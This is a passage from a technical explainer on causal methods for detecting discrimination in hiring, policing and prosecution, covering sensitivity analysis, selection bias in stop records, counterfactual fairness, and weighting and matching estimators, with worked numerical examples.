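For the first employer, f = 0.21 and the robustness value is 18.8%. A confounder that explains at least 18.8% of the remaining variation in both sex and hiring could account for the gap, but one that explains less than 18.8% of each could not. Experience explains more than this share for sex and less for hiring, yet it still accounts for the gap, so the auditor also has to consider confounders that explain unequal shares of the two. At one extreme, a confounder that explained all the remaining variation in hiring would need to explain only 4.2% of the remaining variation in sex.

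A larger sample with the same rates would have the same robustness value. The auditor can also calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to make the estimate non-significant at the 5% level. This threshold depends on sample size, and with these 200 applicants it is only 6.6%.

### Comparing a confounder with recorded covariates

It is hard to judge whether an unnamed confounder could explain 18.8% of the variation in a variable, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the confounder with covariates in the data. They use a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in an attack on their village had more favourable attitudes to peace. The estimated effect of injury is 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9%.

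The procedure starts with a covariate likely to be among the strongest influences. Cinelli and Hazlett choose gender, because bombing within a village was largely indiscriminate but the militia targeted women for sexual violence. They then calculate how strong a confounder would be if it explained as much of the variation in injury and in attitudes as gender does. It would explain 1% of the remaining variation in injury and 12% in attitudes, and adjusting for it would leave 77% of the estimate. A confounder twice as strong would leave 55%, and one three times as strong would leave 32%, which would no longer be statistically significant.

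An auditor could make the same comparison with applicants' degrees, but should not take the degree's strength directly from a regression that omits the confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate a treatment with no effect, a recorded covariate, and an unrecorded confounder as strong as that covariate. The estimated effect is 0.5 when the confounder is omitted. Adjusting for a confounder as strong as the covariate lowers the estimate only to 0.31 under the simple comparison, but to the correct value of zero under their formula. The simple comparison fails partly because the treatment is a collider, so holding it fixed distorts the covariate's coefficient.

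Even a correct comparison depends on the choice of covariate, and a weak one makes any result look robust. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to expect the bias from recorded covariates to be informative about the bias from unrecorded ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the relative importance of two variables can be defined in several ways, each of which leads to a different robustness check.

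### When the estimate is zero

When an employer passes a test of conditional independence, an unmeasured confounder may still be hiding an effect. The second employer's robustness value is zero only because its estimate is zero, which leaves no gap to explain away. The auditor instead needs to know how strong a confounder would have to be to hide an effect that matters.

Cinelli and Hazlett note that their tools also apply to confounders that hide an effect. The auditor can put the size of the hidden effect into the formula in place of the estimate. A confounder would have to explain 18.1% of the remaining variation in both sex and hiring to hide the actual 20-point effect, but only 4.9% to hide a 5-point effect. Equal rates are therefore weak evidence against a small amount of discrimination unless the auditor has recorded nearly everything that matters.

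*Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* offers an alternative, a confidence interval for the average effect that widens as Γ increases.

### Why a robustness value cannot verify unconfoundedness

A hypothetical third employer ignores experience and hires 50% of women and 70% of men because it prefers men. Without experience, its records are identical to the first employer's, so its robustness value is also 18.8%. No calculation from these records can show that the third employer's gap is entirely an effect of sex while the first employer's is entirely a result of confounding.

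For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a threshold above which a result counts as safe. They think a robustness value of 15% offers little reassurance in a poorly controlled study, where a confounder that strong might easily exist, but more when the researcher knows how people came to receive the treatment. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett add that sensitivity analysis should not become another test for a study to "pass".

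The main benefit of a sensitivity analysis is that it makes arguments about confounding more specific, which could help in court. The National Research Council commissioned a study of US federal court opinions on racial discrimination in employment. One of the main reasons judges gave for not relying on statistics was a lack of controls for non-discriminatory explanations. With a sensitivity analysis, an employer that blames a gap on experience would have to argue that experience differs enough between the groups, and affects hiring enough, to produce the gap, and the applicant would have to argue that it doesn't. Evidence from outside the records, such as a sample of the original applications, could then settle the dispute.

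### Fair predictions under hidden confounding

Confounding can also affect prediction models designed to be fair. Kilbertus and colleagues study *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a model to make the same prediction for a person as it would have made if they had belonged to another group. In one example, they predict US law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They assume that race affects both predictors and that earlier grades affect test scores.

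Their method compares two causal models:

1. Model A assumes no hidden confounding. The researchers use it to calculate the part of each student's grades and test score that race does not account for, then train a predictor on those parts alone.
2. Model B has the same structure but allows the unexplained parts of grades and test scores to be correlated, as they would be if an unrecorded trait such as diligence raised both. The researchers set the size of the correlation and refit the model.
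3. They use Model B to calculate the grades and score each student would have had as a member of another racial group.
4. They enter these values into the predictor from Model A. The average squared change in its predictions is the measure of unfairness.

If Model A is right, the predictions do not change. If the hidden trait exists, Model A overstates how much earlier grades raise test scores, so it miscalculates the score a student would have had as another race. Repeating steps 2 to 4 with stronger correlations shows how quickly the predictions become unfair. With more than two covariates, the researchers search for the combination of correlations within a chosen limit that makes the predictions least fair.

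In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then increased again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump came from a slightly wrong model and the final increase from numerical instability. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where the predictor estimated health from job satisfaction and related measures. In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which did not use race. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much they changed with race.

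This method covers only confounding between covariates. Schröder and colleagues also allow hidden common causes of race and the outcome, of race and its mediators, and of race and the recorded confounders. They build on a template from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) that separates the ways race and an outcome can be associated. In the prison example, these are a direct effect of race on the sentence, an indirect effect through the defendant's history, and a spurious association due to common causes.

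Hidden confounding makes it impossible to calculate the three parts exactly, so Schröder and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for each. The bounds depend on a parameter that is also called Γ but is defined differently from Rosenbaum's. This Γ limits how much the hidden variable's distribution among people who have a given attribute can differ from its distribution if everyone were assigned that attribute. The researchers then train a predictor to be accurate while keeping the worst-case bounds close to zero.

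They tested this on synthetic data with a hidden common cause of the attribute and the outcome. The table gives the average bounds over five runs.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair with allowance for hidden confounding | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

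Ignoring hidden confounding preserved most of the lower bound on the direct effect, although this result varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.05).

Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders from a survey of US prison inmates. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while their model predicted similar lengths. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test because nobody knows the true effects in the survey, and an effect can exist even when average sentences are similar, just as it can when hiring rates are equal. The comparison also omits the predictor that assumes no hidden confounding, so we can't tell how much the added protection against hidden confounding contributed. The bounds are guaranteed to contain the true effects only if Γ is large enough, which the user has to judge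 from knowledge of how courts sentence offenders.

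## Data already selected by earlier decisions

The employer's records cover everyone who applied, but police records usually cover only people officers stopped, and a prosecutor's files only people they arrested. If race affected the decision to stop or arrest someone, the minority and white people in the records can differ even if the police first saw both groups in identical circumstances. This is *selection bias*, an error that comes from how cases got into the data.

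Let A=1 for a minority civilian and A=0 for a white civilian, so effects are minority minus white. Let M=1 if an officer stops or arrests the person, which puts them in the records.

### How a stop links race to suspicion

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, study the force that police use during stops. The core of their causal diagram is

race (A) → stop (M) ← suspicion (U) → force (Y),

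with further arrows from race to force and from stop to force. Suspicion here includes the officer's sense of threat, which the records rarely capture. The stop is a collider, because race and suspicion both affect it. Every case in the records has M=1, so anyone who analyses them is holding the collider fixed, whether or not they mean to. If officers need less suspicion to stop a minority civilian, the white people they stop will have aroused more suspicion on average. Suspicion also makes force more likely, so the comparison makes the treatment of white people look harsher than it is.

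Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which officers stop minority civilians for as little as jaywalking but white civilians only for serious crimes such as assault. Suppose that in each group, officers see 100 people committing assault and 300 jaywalking.

| Encounter | Minority civilians stopped | Force used | White civilians stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 100 of 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 of 100 | 40 (40%) |
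| Jaywalking | 300 of 300 | 60 (20%) | 0 of 300 | none |
| Both | 400 of 400 | 110 (27.5%) | 100 of 400 | 40 (40%) |

Suppose also that officers would have used force against 10% of the white jaywalkers if they had stopped them. Being a minority civilian then raises the chance of force by 10 percentage points in both kinds of encounter. But officers used force in 27.5% of the recorded minority stops and 40% of the recorded white stops, a gap of −12.5 points, which looks like discrimination against white people. The gap is reversed because assault makes up a quarter of the minority stops but all of the white stops, even though it makes up a quarter of the encounters in each group.

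If the records listed the offence, an analyst could compare the assaults and would find the 10-point effect there. But the records would still include no white jaywalkers to compare with the minority ones. No form reliably records how threatened the officer felt, either.

### Correcting for stops that would not have happened

Knox and colleagues divide encounters into four groups by what the officer would do with a civilian of each race:

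- *always-stop*: the officer would stop anyone
- *minority-only*: the officer would stop a minority civilian but not a white one
- *white-only*: the reverse
- *never-stop*: the officer would stop nobody

Minority stops in the records are a mixture of the first two groups, and white stops are a mixture of the first and third. Nobody can be certain which group a particular stop belongs to.

Their main interest is the total effect of race, which includes its effect on the stop. Would officers have used force against this minority civilian if the person in the same encounter had been white? In a minority-only stop the answer is no, because there would have been no stop. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that are minority-only. The effect among minority civilians whom officers stopped is then

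minority force rate − (1 − ρ) × white force rate.

In the example, ρ is 300/400 = 0.75, so the effect is 27.5 − 0.25 × 40 = 17.5 points. This exceeds 10 points because it also includes the force resulting from needless stops.

Knox and colleagues make four assumptions. First, officers use force only during stops, and the records include all of it. Second, there are no white-only stops. Third, force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in minority-only ones. Fourth, given the covariates, police meet minority and white civilians in equivalent circumstances, which is a version of unconfoundedness. They do not insist that the fourth assumption is true, but argue that a serious problem remains even if it is.

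The records contain almost no information about ρ, so it has to come from elsewhere. Knox and colleagues derived a value of 0.32 for Black civilians from a 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared the rates at which New York police stopped each group with earlier arrest rates. They then reanalysed about 5 million stops by the same police force between 2003 and 2013. A conventional analysis implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened if those civilians had been white. The corrected figure was 39%. (In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table of results for Black civilians. Fixing it changed the numbers slightly and none of the conclusions.)

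Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, replace the difference with a ratio, which requires neither ρ nor the assumption that white-only stops never happen:

risk ratio = (minority force rate ÷ white force rate) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian ÷ odds that an encounter does).

In the example, this is (27.5/40) × (4/1) = 2.75, which matches the ratio of the 110 minority civilians to the 40 white civilians who experienced force. For Black and white civilians in the New York data, the first factor alone was 1.29. The full ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which outside survey supplied the odds for encounters.

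These large ratios deserve little weight, because the surveys cover residents or people who reported contact with the police, not everyone officers see. If officers patrol more in Black neighbourhoods, their encounters involve Black civilians more often than the surveys suggest, and the ratios are too high. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations. They also had no data on visible features of civilians that are associated with both race and criminal activity. The missing data may have inflated the ratios, but they think it highly implausible that this explains the whole disparity.

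They also warn against using the effect among people in the records to infer the effect among everyone the police see, because the two can have opposite signs. This can happen if white-only stops exist and most encounters are with white civilians. The records then contain many white-only stops, in which being white led to the force, even if race works against minorities overall.

### The prosecutor's separate decision

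*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2022) argues that an earlier biased decision need not prevent researchers from studying a later one. Its main example is a prosecutor who reads the file on someone the police have arrested and decides whether to bring charges.

In this example, the officer perceives the suspect's race before the arrest, and the prosecutor perceives it later, on opening the file. The arrest can therefore be a consequence of the officer's perception but not of the prosecutor's. In a study of the prosecutor, the arrest is already fixed, much as an applicant's choice of post is fixed before the employer opens the application.

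Now let A be the race that the prosecutor perceives, Y the charging decision, and M=1 an arrest. Gaebler and colleagues define the *second-stage effect* as

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M=1],

the average effect of the prosecutor's perception among people whom the police arrested. To estimate it, they assume *subset ignorability*:

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, M=1, for a=0 and a=1.

This is unconfoundedness within the records. It would fail if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst does not have and that were more common in white suspects' cases.

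Their identification theorem also requires positivity among the people arrested. The proof repeats the two steps used for the employer, with M=1 added throughout, and gives

second-stage effect = Σ (E[Y | A=1, X=x, M=1] − E[Y | A=0, X=x, M=1]) × P(X=x | M=1).

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the prosecutor's files. The analyst does not need to know why the police arrested anyone or whom they let go.

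The officer's report can even be dishonest. Suppose the police arrest 100 Black and 100 white people for the same behaviour, but report seeing 60 of the Black suspects and 40 of the white suspects dealing drugs. Regardless of race, the prosecutor charges 80% of suspects whose report mentions dealing and 30% of the others. The prosecutor therefore charges 60% of the Black suspects and 50% of the white suspects. Among suspects with the same kind of report, the rates are equal, so the second-stage effect is zero. This is correct for the prosecutor's decisions, but those decisions still pass on a 10-point gap that the police created.

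### A simulated prosecutor

Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the true effect. The simulated officers were more likely to arrest Black people than white people who behaved the same way, and more likely to report seeing them deal drugs. The prosecutor's decision depended only on perceived race, criminal record and the officer's report. The researchers tried five levels of discrimination in arrests and five in charging, and generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 encounters for each of the 25 combinations.

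At every level of discrimination in arrests, when the analysis included the record and the report, the estimates were correct on average and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94% to 96% of datasets. Without the report, the estimates were too low, and the intervals contained the true effect in 1% to 30% of datasets.

The simulation's settings show how selection contributed to this error. On the street, 30% of white people and 20% of Black people were dealing drugs. Among people arrested, even at the lowest level of discrimination in arrests, 63% of white people and 33% of Black people were dealing, because officers arrested many Black people who were not. The reports on white suspects were therefore more damaging on average, even though officers exaggerated in their reports on Black suspects. Leaving out the reports lowered the estimated effect by only about 2 points,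 while the true effects ranged from 20 to 40 points. The intervals missed the true effect so often because the large datasets made them very narrow.

The simulation confirms that the theorem works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that real prosecutors rely only on information in an analyst's data.

### A real prosecutor's office

The same researchers studied felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 in a large US county. They adjusted for the alleged offences, criminal history, the place and time of the incident, and details such as weapons and body-camera footage.

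| Comparison | Cases | Raw charging rates | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | 25,918 | 51% and 50% | −0.008 | −0.018 to 0.002 |
| Men minus women | 34,871 | 51% and 45% | 0.025 | 0.014 to 0.037 |

Prosecutors thus charged Black suspects about as often as similar white suspects, and charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women. Nearly every kind of case included suspects from both groups, so positivity was not a concern. However, prosecutors also used information that the dataset lacked, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability may not have held.

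Gaebler and colleagues therefore applied Cinelli and Hazlett's sensitivity analysis. A missing factor as strong as criminal history, or as the use of a weapon, could not have reversed either estimate. One as strong as the alleged offences or the district could have reversed the estimate for race and nearly reversed the one for sex. But an estimate of −0.8 points is fairly easy to reverse, so the possible size of a hidden effect is more informative. In the most extreme case they considered, a missing factor as strong as all the covariates except the alleged offences could have produced an effect of race above 13 points.

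They conclude that perceived race and sex had limited effects on charging in this county. That is plausible if the missing evidence was much less important than the recorded evidence, but the sensitivity analysis can't establish this. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) provide some independent support. They randomly varied the suspect's race in cases written for their experiment and found no racial bias in prosecutors' charging decisions. However, Rehavi and Starr (2014) found that charging decisions in US federal cases were a major source of racial gaps in sentences.

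A second-stage effect of zero would still leave earlier decisions unexamined. In 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly identical rates. But 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. The study could not determine how much of this disparity came from discrimination by the police.

### Does subset ignorability require a coincidence?

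Knox and colleagues replied to an early draft of this work in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). They argue that subset ignorability is a "knife-edge" condition, which holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly.

In the example of stops for assault and jaywalking, subset ignorability requires that the minority and white people who were stopped would face the same average risk of force if officers perceived them all as belonging to one race. Three quarters of the minority stops are for jaywalking and all the white stops are for assault, so this would be true only if officers used force equally often for both offenses.

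White-only stops could restore the balance, but only by luck. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, assaults make up two sevenths of potential stops, jaywalking four sevenths and white-only encounters one seventh. If officers perceived everyone as white, they would use force in 50% of the assaults, 37.5% of the jaywalking encounters and 25% of the white-only encounters. The average would then be 41.7% for the mix of encounters in minority stops (⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 37.5%) and also for the mix in white stops (⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 25%). A small change to any of these numbers would make the two averages differ. If the police also meet minority and white civilians in different circumstances, the resulting omitted-variable bias has to offset the selection bias exactly.

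The algebra is correct, but subset ignorability can hold without biases happening to cancel. Knox and colleagues accept that the problem disappears if any one of three arrows is missing: from race to the stop, from suspicion to the stop, or from suspicion to the later decision. If a prosecutor sees only the file, the third arrow is missing once the analyst has the same file. One case may have begun with an assault and another with jaywalking, but if the two files are identical, the prosecutor has no way to treat them differently.

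If the analyst lacks part of the file, the two sides are largely describing the same error, which Gaebler and colleagues call omitted-variable bias and Knox and colleagues attribute to selection. Knox and colleagues add a reason to worry about the missing information, because biased arrests can make it differ between groups among the people arrested even if it was distributed equally across groups among the people the police saw.

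The political scientist Macartan Humphreys examined the dispute in two online notes. In *collider independence*, he confirms that an early counterexample from Gaebler and colleagues was genuine. In *bias both ways*, he describes the disputed condition as a border, because the bias can run in opposite directions on either side of it.

Suppose that officers stop 60% of the white people they see committing assault and 20% of the white jaywalkers. If they stop 90% of the minority civilians they see committing assault and 30% of the minority jaywalkers, both rates are one and a half times as high, and assaults make up half of each group's stops. Race is then unrelated to the offence among the people stopped, despite the discrimination. If officers stop more than 30% of the minority jaywalkers, the minority stops become less serious on average and the records understate bias in the use of force.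 If they stop fewer than 30%, the records overstate it. Knox and colleagues rule out overstatement by assuming that force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in minority-only ones. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how officers behave, and their conclusion about the direction of the bias depends on it.

### One decision-maker or two

Subset ignorability is plausible for a prosecutor who works from a file that the analyst can also read, as Gaebler and colleagues argue. It is far less believable when one person makes both decisions, and Knox and colleagues are right to doubt it for an officer who stops someone and then decides whether to use force. The officer still remembers the suspicion that led to the stop, and the analyst has no record of it. Gaebler and colleagues' early draft treated the difference between one and two decision-makers as unimportant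 because the theorem applies to both. The later version concedes that measuring discrimination in an officer's use of force is "challenging".

It also suggests that an officer's perception of race could change between the two decisions, for example when a driver shows a licence with an unexpected name. Such a change would help define a second-stage effect for a single officer, but it would not supply the missing information about suspicion.

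Many cases fall in between. A prosecutor who calls the arresting officer may learn of suspicions that are not in the file. An auditor who has only the applications that reached a final interview can study the interview panel's decisions if the panel knew nothing beyond those applications, but will struggle if the manager who chose the shortlist also chose whom to hire.

The two sides also estimate different effects. The second-stage effect takes the stop or arrest as given, whereas the total effect includes it. A minority jaywalker who is needlessly stopped and then subjected to force has grounds to object to both decisions, but the second-stage effect covers only the use of force, even if the stop is perfectly recorded. Gaebler and colleagues reply that every analysis has to start somewhere. An effect measured from the moment an officer sees someone leaves out the decision to patrol that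 neighbourhood, which may also have depended on race. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their estimates.

### Counting the people whom police let go

For the total effect, the most useful extra information is the number of people from each group whom the police saw. Multiplying each group's force rate by its stop rate then gives

27.5% × 100% − 40% × 25% = 17.5 points

in the example, without any need to know which stops were discriminatory. Knox and colleagues propose collecting these numbers with traffic cameras, which photograph every passing car. Researchers could use the number plates to find out which drivers the police stopped. The design still requires unconfoundedness, but this is easier to defend because the cameras record most of what an officer could see before a stop. It would suit searches and tickets better than shootings, which are too rare to study this way.

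Later work still focuses on the missing encounters. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) also points out that stop records alone cannot show how likely police were to stop the minority drivers they saw. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses data on people's movements around New York, which are a better guide to whom officers meet than a census of residents. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) varies ρ and also allows for police meeting minority and white civilians in different circumstances, which makes the earlier correction unreliable even if ρ is right.

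In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine two older tests. One compares how often decision-makers take an action against each group, and the other compares how often the action succeeds, such as how often a search finds something illegal. Either test alone can give the wrong answer. Gaebler and Goel prove that, under a certain assumption, at least one test must be right, so the conclusion is reliable when both tests agree. The assumption held approximately in the lending, education and criminal justice data they examined. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread racial discrimination.

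## Estimating the effect, and strata without comparable cases

Even if the employer's records cover everyone who applied and contain every covariate that unconfoundedness requires, an analyst still has to estimate the effect from a limited number of applicants. With two posts, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. But real records may contain dozens of covariates, and then most women have no man in the data who matches them on every one.

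### Stratification

*Stratification* applies the adjustment formula directly to the hiring rates in each stratum. It assumes nothing about how the covariates influence hiring, but the strata quickly become too small as covariates are added. Ten yes-or-no covariates create 1,024 strata, so 1,000 applicants average less than one per stratum, and a stratum with only men can't be used to compare men's and women's hiring rates. Broader strata, such as ten-year age bands, contain more people but leave age differences within each band.

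### Inverse probability weighting

The *propensity score* condenses all the covariates into one number, the probability that someone with those covariates has A=1:

e(x) = P(A=1 | X=x).

For the employer with two posts, the propensity score is 0.2 at the easy post and 0.8 at the hard one. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a balancing score because weights based on it can give both groups the same distribution of covariates.

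*Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) does this by counting each woman 1/e(x) times and each man 1/(1 − e(x)) times.

| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, easy post | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 300 |
| Men, easy post | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 300 |
| Women, hard post | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 100 |
| Men, hard post | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 100 |

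After weighting, each sex has 1,000 applicants, half for each post. The weighted hiring rate is 400/1,000 = 40% for both, so the average effect is zero. To estimate the effect among women, the analyst leaves the women unweighted and weights each man by e(x)/(1 − e(x)), which is 0.25 at the easy post and 4 at the hard one. The weighted men then have the same mix of posts as the women and the same hiring rate, 28%, so the effect among women is also zero.

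With many covariates, the analyst has to estimate the scores, usually by logistic regression, and a bad model produces bad weights. If the model gave every applicant a score of 0.5, all the weights would be 2 and the weighted estimate would equal the raw gap of −24 points. Comparing the covariate distributions of the two weighted groups would reveal this mistake, because the women would still be applying mostly for the hard post.

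### Matching

*Matching* pairs each woman with a similar man and uses the hiring decision he received as an estimate of her Y(0). The analyst chooses a measure of similarity, often the difference in propensity scores, and uses it to find matches. After checking that the matched groups have similar covariates, the analyst compares their hiring rates. The difference estimates the effect among the women who have a match.

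Exact matching pairs a woman only with men who have the same covariates as she does. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs her with the most similar man available, however different he is, unless the analyst sets a maximum distance, called a caliper. Full matching divides people into small sets that each contain at least one woman and one man.

At the employer's hard post, 400 women need matches but only 100 men applied. If each man can be matched only once, 300 women drop out of the estimate. Half of the 200 women who remain applied for the hard post, compared with 80% of all the women. If men can be matched repeatedly, all the women stay in, but each man at the hard post is matched to four women on average, so the estimate depends heavily on the decisions about those 100 men.

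### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the propensity score with an outcome model, m₁(x), which predicts the hiring rate for women with covariates x. It estimates E[Y(1)] by averaging this quantity over all the applicants:

m₁(X) + A × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X).

The first term predicts the decision each applicant would receive as a woman. The second corrects these predictions using the errors among actual women, weighted as in IPW. The corresponding formula for men gives E[Y(0)].

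Suppose the outcome models ignore the post, so they predict 28% for every applicant when sex is set to woman and 52% when it is set to man. If the propensity scores are right, the corrections are +12 and −12 points, and both estimates become 40%. Suppose instead that the propensity scores are wrong, at 0.5 for everyone, but the outcome models use the true rates at each post. The predictions then average 40% for each sex, and the corrections are zero. If both kinds of model are wrong in these ways, the estimated effect is 28 − 52 = −24 points.

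One good model is therefore enough for the estimate, but not for its confidence interval. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) shows, for an estimator of demographic parity, that the main bias comes from the product of the two models' errors. The bias disappears as the data grow if either error does, but valid intervals are guaranteed only if both models converge to the truth. Doubly robust estimators still divide by e(x), so they too can become unstable when e(x) is very small.

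### Why a logistic coefficient is not the average effect

For yes-or-no decisions, many analysts fit a logistic regression,

log(odds of being hired) = δ + βA + θX,

and report the *odds ratio*, exp(β). The odds are the probability of being hired divided by the probability of being rejected. Even if the model is correct and nothing confounds the comparison, β is not the average treatment effect, which is a difference between probabilities.

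Suppose that an employer has two equally popular posts and that women and men apply for each in equal numbers.

| Post | Women hired | Men hired | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | −30 points |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | −30 points |
| Both | 35% | 65% | 0.29 | −30 points |

A logistic regression that includes the post gives an odds ratio of 0.25, but the odds ratio for the whole population is 0.29. The two differ even though there is no confounding and the difference in percentage points is the same in every row, a property of odds ratios that statisticians call *non-collapsibility*. Converting an odds ratio into percentage points also requires knowing the hiring rate. If the employer hired 2% of men, an odds ratio of 0.25 would mean that it hired 0.5% of women, a gap of 1.5 points.

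An analyst can get an average effect from a logistic regression by predicting each applicant's chance of being hired, once as a woman and once as a man, and averaging the differences. Liu and colleagues calculate an overall odds ratio from the weighted hiring rates, p₁ for women and p₀ for men, as p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)).

### Combinations that cannot occur

A stratum may contain no women because the combination is impossible or because none happened to apply. Suppose the employer opens a post in a mine, in a country whose law bars women from working underground. No woman will ever apply, however long the auditor collects records. Now suppose the employer opens a post in a warehouse, where women are 10% of the potential applicants. If eight people apply, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all of them are men. In that case the two posts look the same in the records, and the auditor has to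 know about the law to tell them apart.

An impossible combination is a *structural* or *deterministic* violation of positivity, and a chance gap is a *random* or *stochastic* one. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* illustrates the structural kind with hysterectomy, which someone born without a uterus cannot have. More data will eventually fill a chance gap, and until then the analyst can use a model that draws on data from similar strata. For a structural violation, Liu and colleagues conclude that the average effect over the whole population is not identifiable, so the analyst has to study a different population.

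An empty stratum may not cause a visible problem in a weighted analysis. If 500 men apply to the mine and the employer hires 300 of them, each applicant there has an ordinary-looking weight of 1/(1 − 0) = 1. The men's weighted hiring rate over all three posts is 700/1,500 = 47%, while the women's is still 400/1,000 = 40%. The 7-point gap arises only because the calculation compares men at three posts with women at two.

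### How extreme weights arise

A stratum with very few women causes a different problem. Suppose the employer's third post is technical instead, and that 5 women and 495 men apply. The employer hires one of the women (20%) and 297 of the men (60%). The propensity score is 0.01, so each of the five women has a weight of 100, compared with 5 and 1.25 for the women at the other posts. Those five represent a third of all 1,500 applicants. Hiring one more of them would have raised the estimated hiring rate for women across all posts by 6.7 percentage points.

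The *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, shows how much precision is lost to unequal weighting. For the 505 women it is 42, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 42 equally weighted women.

Analysts can limit such weights in several ways. *Truncation* caps them, here by treating any score below 0.1 as 0.1. *Trimming* drops everyone whose score is below 0.1 or above 0.9. *Overlap weighting* gives each woman a weight of 1 − e(x) and each man a weight of e(x), so strata with similar numbers of women and men have the most influence.

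| Method | Estimated effect | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | −13.3 points | All 1,500 applicants |
| IPW with truncation | −8.0 points | All 1,500, with some bias |
| Overlap weighting | −1.2 points | Mainly applicants for the easy and hard posts |
| Matching within posts, reusing men | −0.4 points | The 505 women who applied |
| IPW with trimming | 0 | The 1,000 applicants for the easy and hard posts |

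These results come from the same hiring decisions. Liu and colleagues stress that truncation keeps the original population and accepts some bias, whereas trimming changes the population. An employer could accurately report "no effect after trimming" even though trimming removed the only post where it hired women at a lower rate than men.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, defend overlap weighting on the grounds that doctors most need evidence about patients who could plausibly receive either treatment. This argument is weaker for discrimination, because an employer may treat women worst in a post with hardly any female applicants, and overlap weighting nearly ignores that post. But keeping the post in the average does not improve the evidence about it. With one hire out of five female applicants, the 95% interval for the women's hiring rate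 runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Reporting the post separately, with the number of women who applied, is more informative.

### The cost of adding covariates

An auditor who worries about confounding will want to add the applicants' degrees, previous jobs and years of experience. Adding them makes unconfoundedness more plausible but positivity less so. The strata become smaller, and the covariates together predict sex more accurately, which pushes the propensity scores towards 0 and 1. A covariate such as membership in a women's engineering society could predict sex almost perfectly.

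Covariates that predict sex but have no other connection with hiring are the easiest to leave out, since they worsen overlap without removing any confounding. *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting* compares methods for data with many such variables. In its simulations, *stable balancing weights* generally performed best. This method finds the weights that vary least while making the covariates approximately equal in the two groups, without using a propensity model.

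Omitting covariates that influence both sex ratios and hiring decisions biases the estimate, but including them may leave no comparable cases.

### An early application to incomes and police stops

Khademi and colleagues used weighting to estimate FACE and matching to estimate FACT in two real datasets. The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census database and records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without its incomplete records, it has 46,033 people and 45 features besides sex. The second dataset covers stops by New York police in 2014. The table gives odds ratios for women compared with men and for Black Hispanic men compared with White men, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

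| Outcome | Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Weighting | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| Income over $50,000 | Full matching | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.71 |
| Arrest after a stop | Weighting | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.68 |
| Arrest after a stop | Full matching | 1.17 | 0.84 to 1.63 |

Khademi and colleagues infer discrimination against women from both income estimates. For the police stops, they report possible racial bias when they use weighting, but a lack of evidence for it when they use matching. They suggest the results differ partly because FACE averages over everyone and FACT over one group.

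That explanation may be unnecessary. The weighted estimate of 1.31 lies well inside the interval from full matching. The researchers also tried three other matching methods, and the four odds ratios ranged from 1.05 to 1.38, so one was higher than the weighted estimate. The data are compatible with the same effect in both cases, with the matching estimates too imprecise to detect it.

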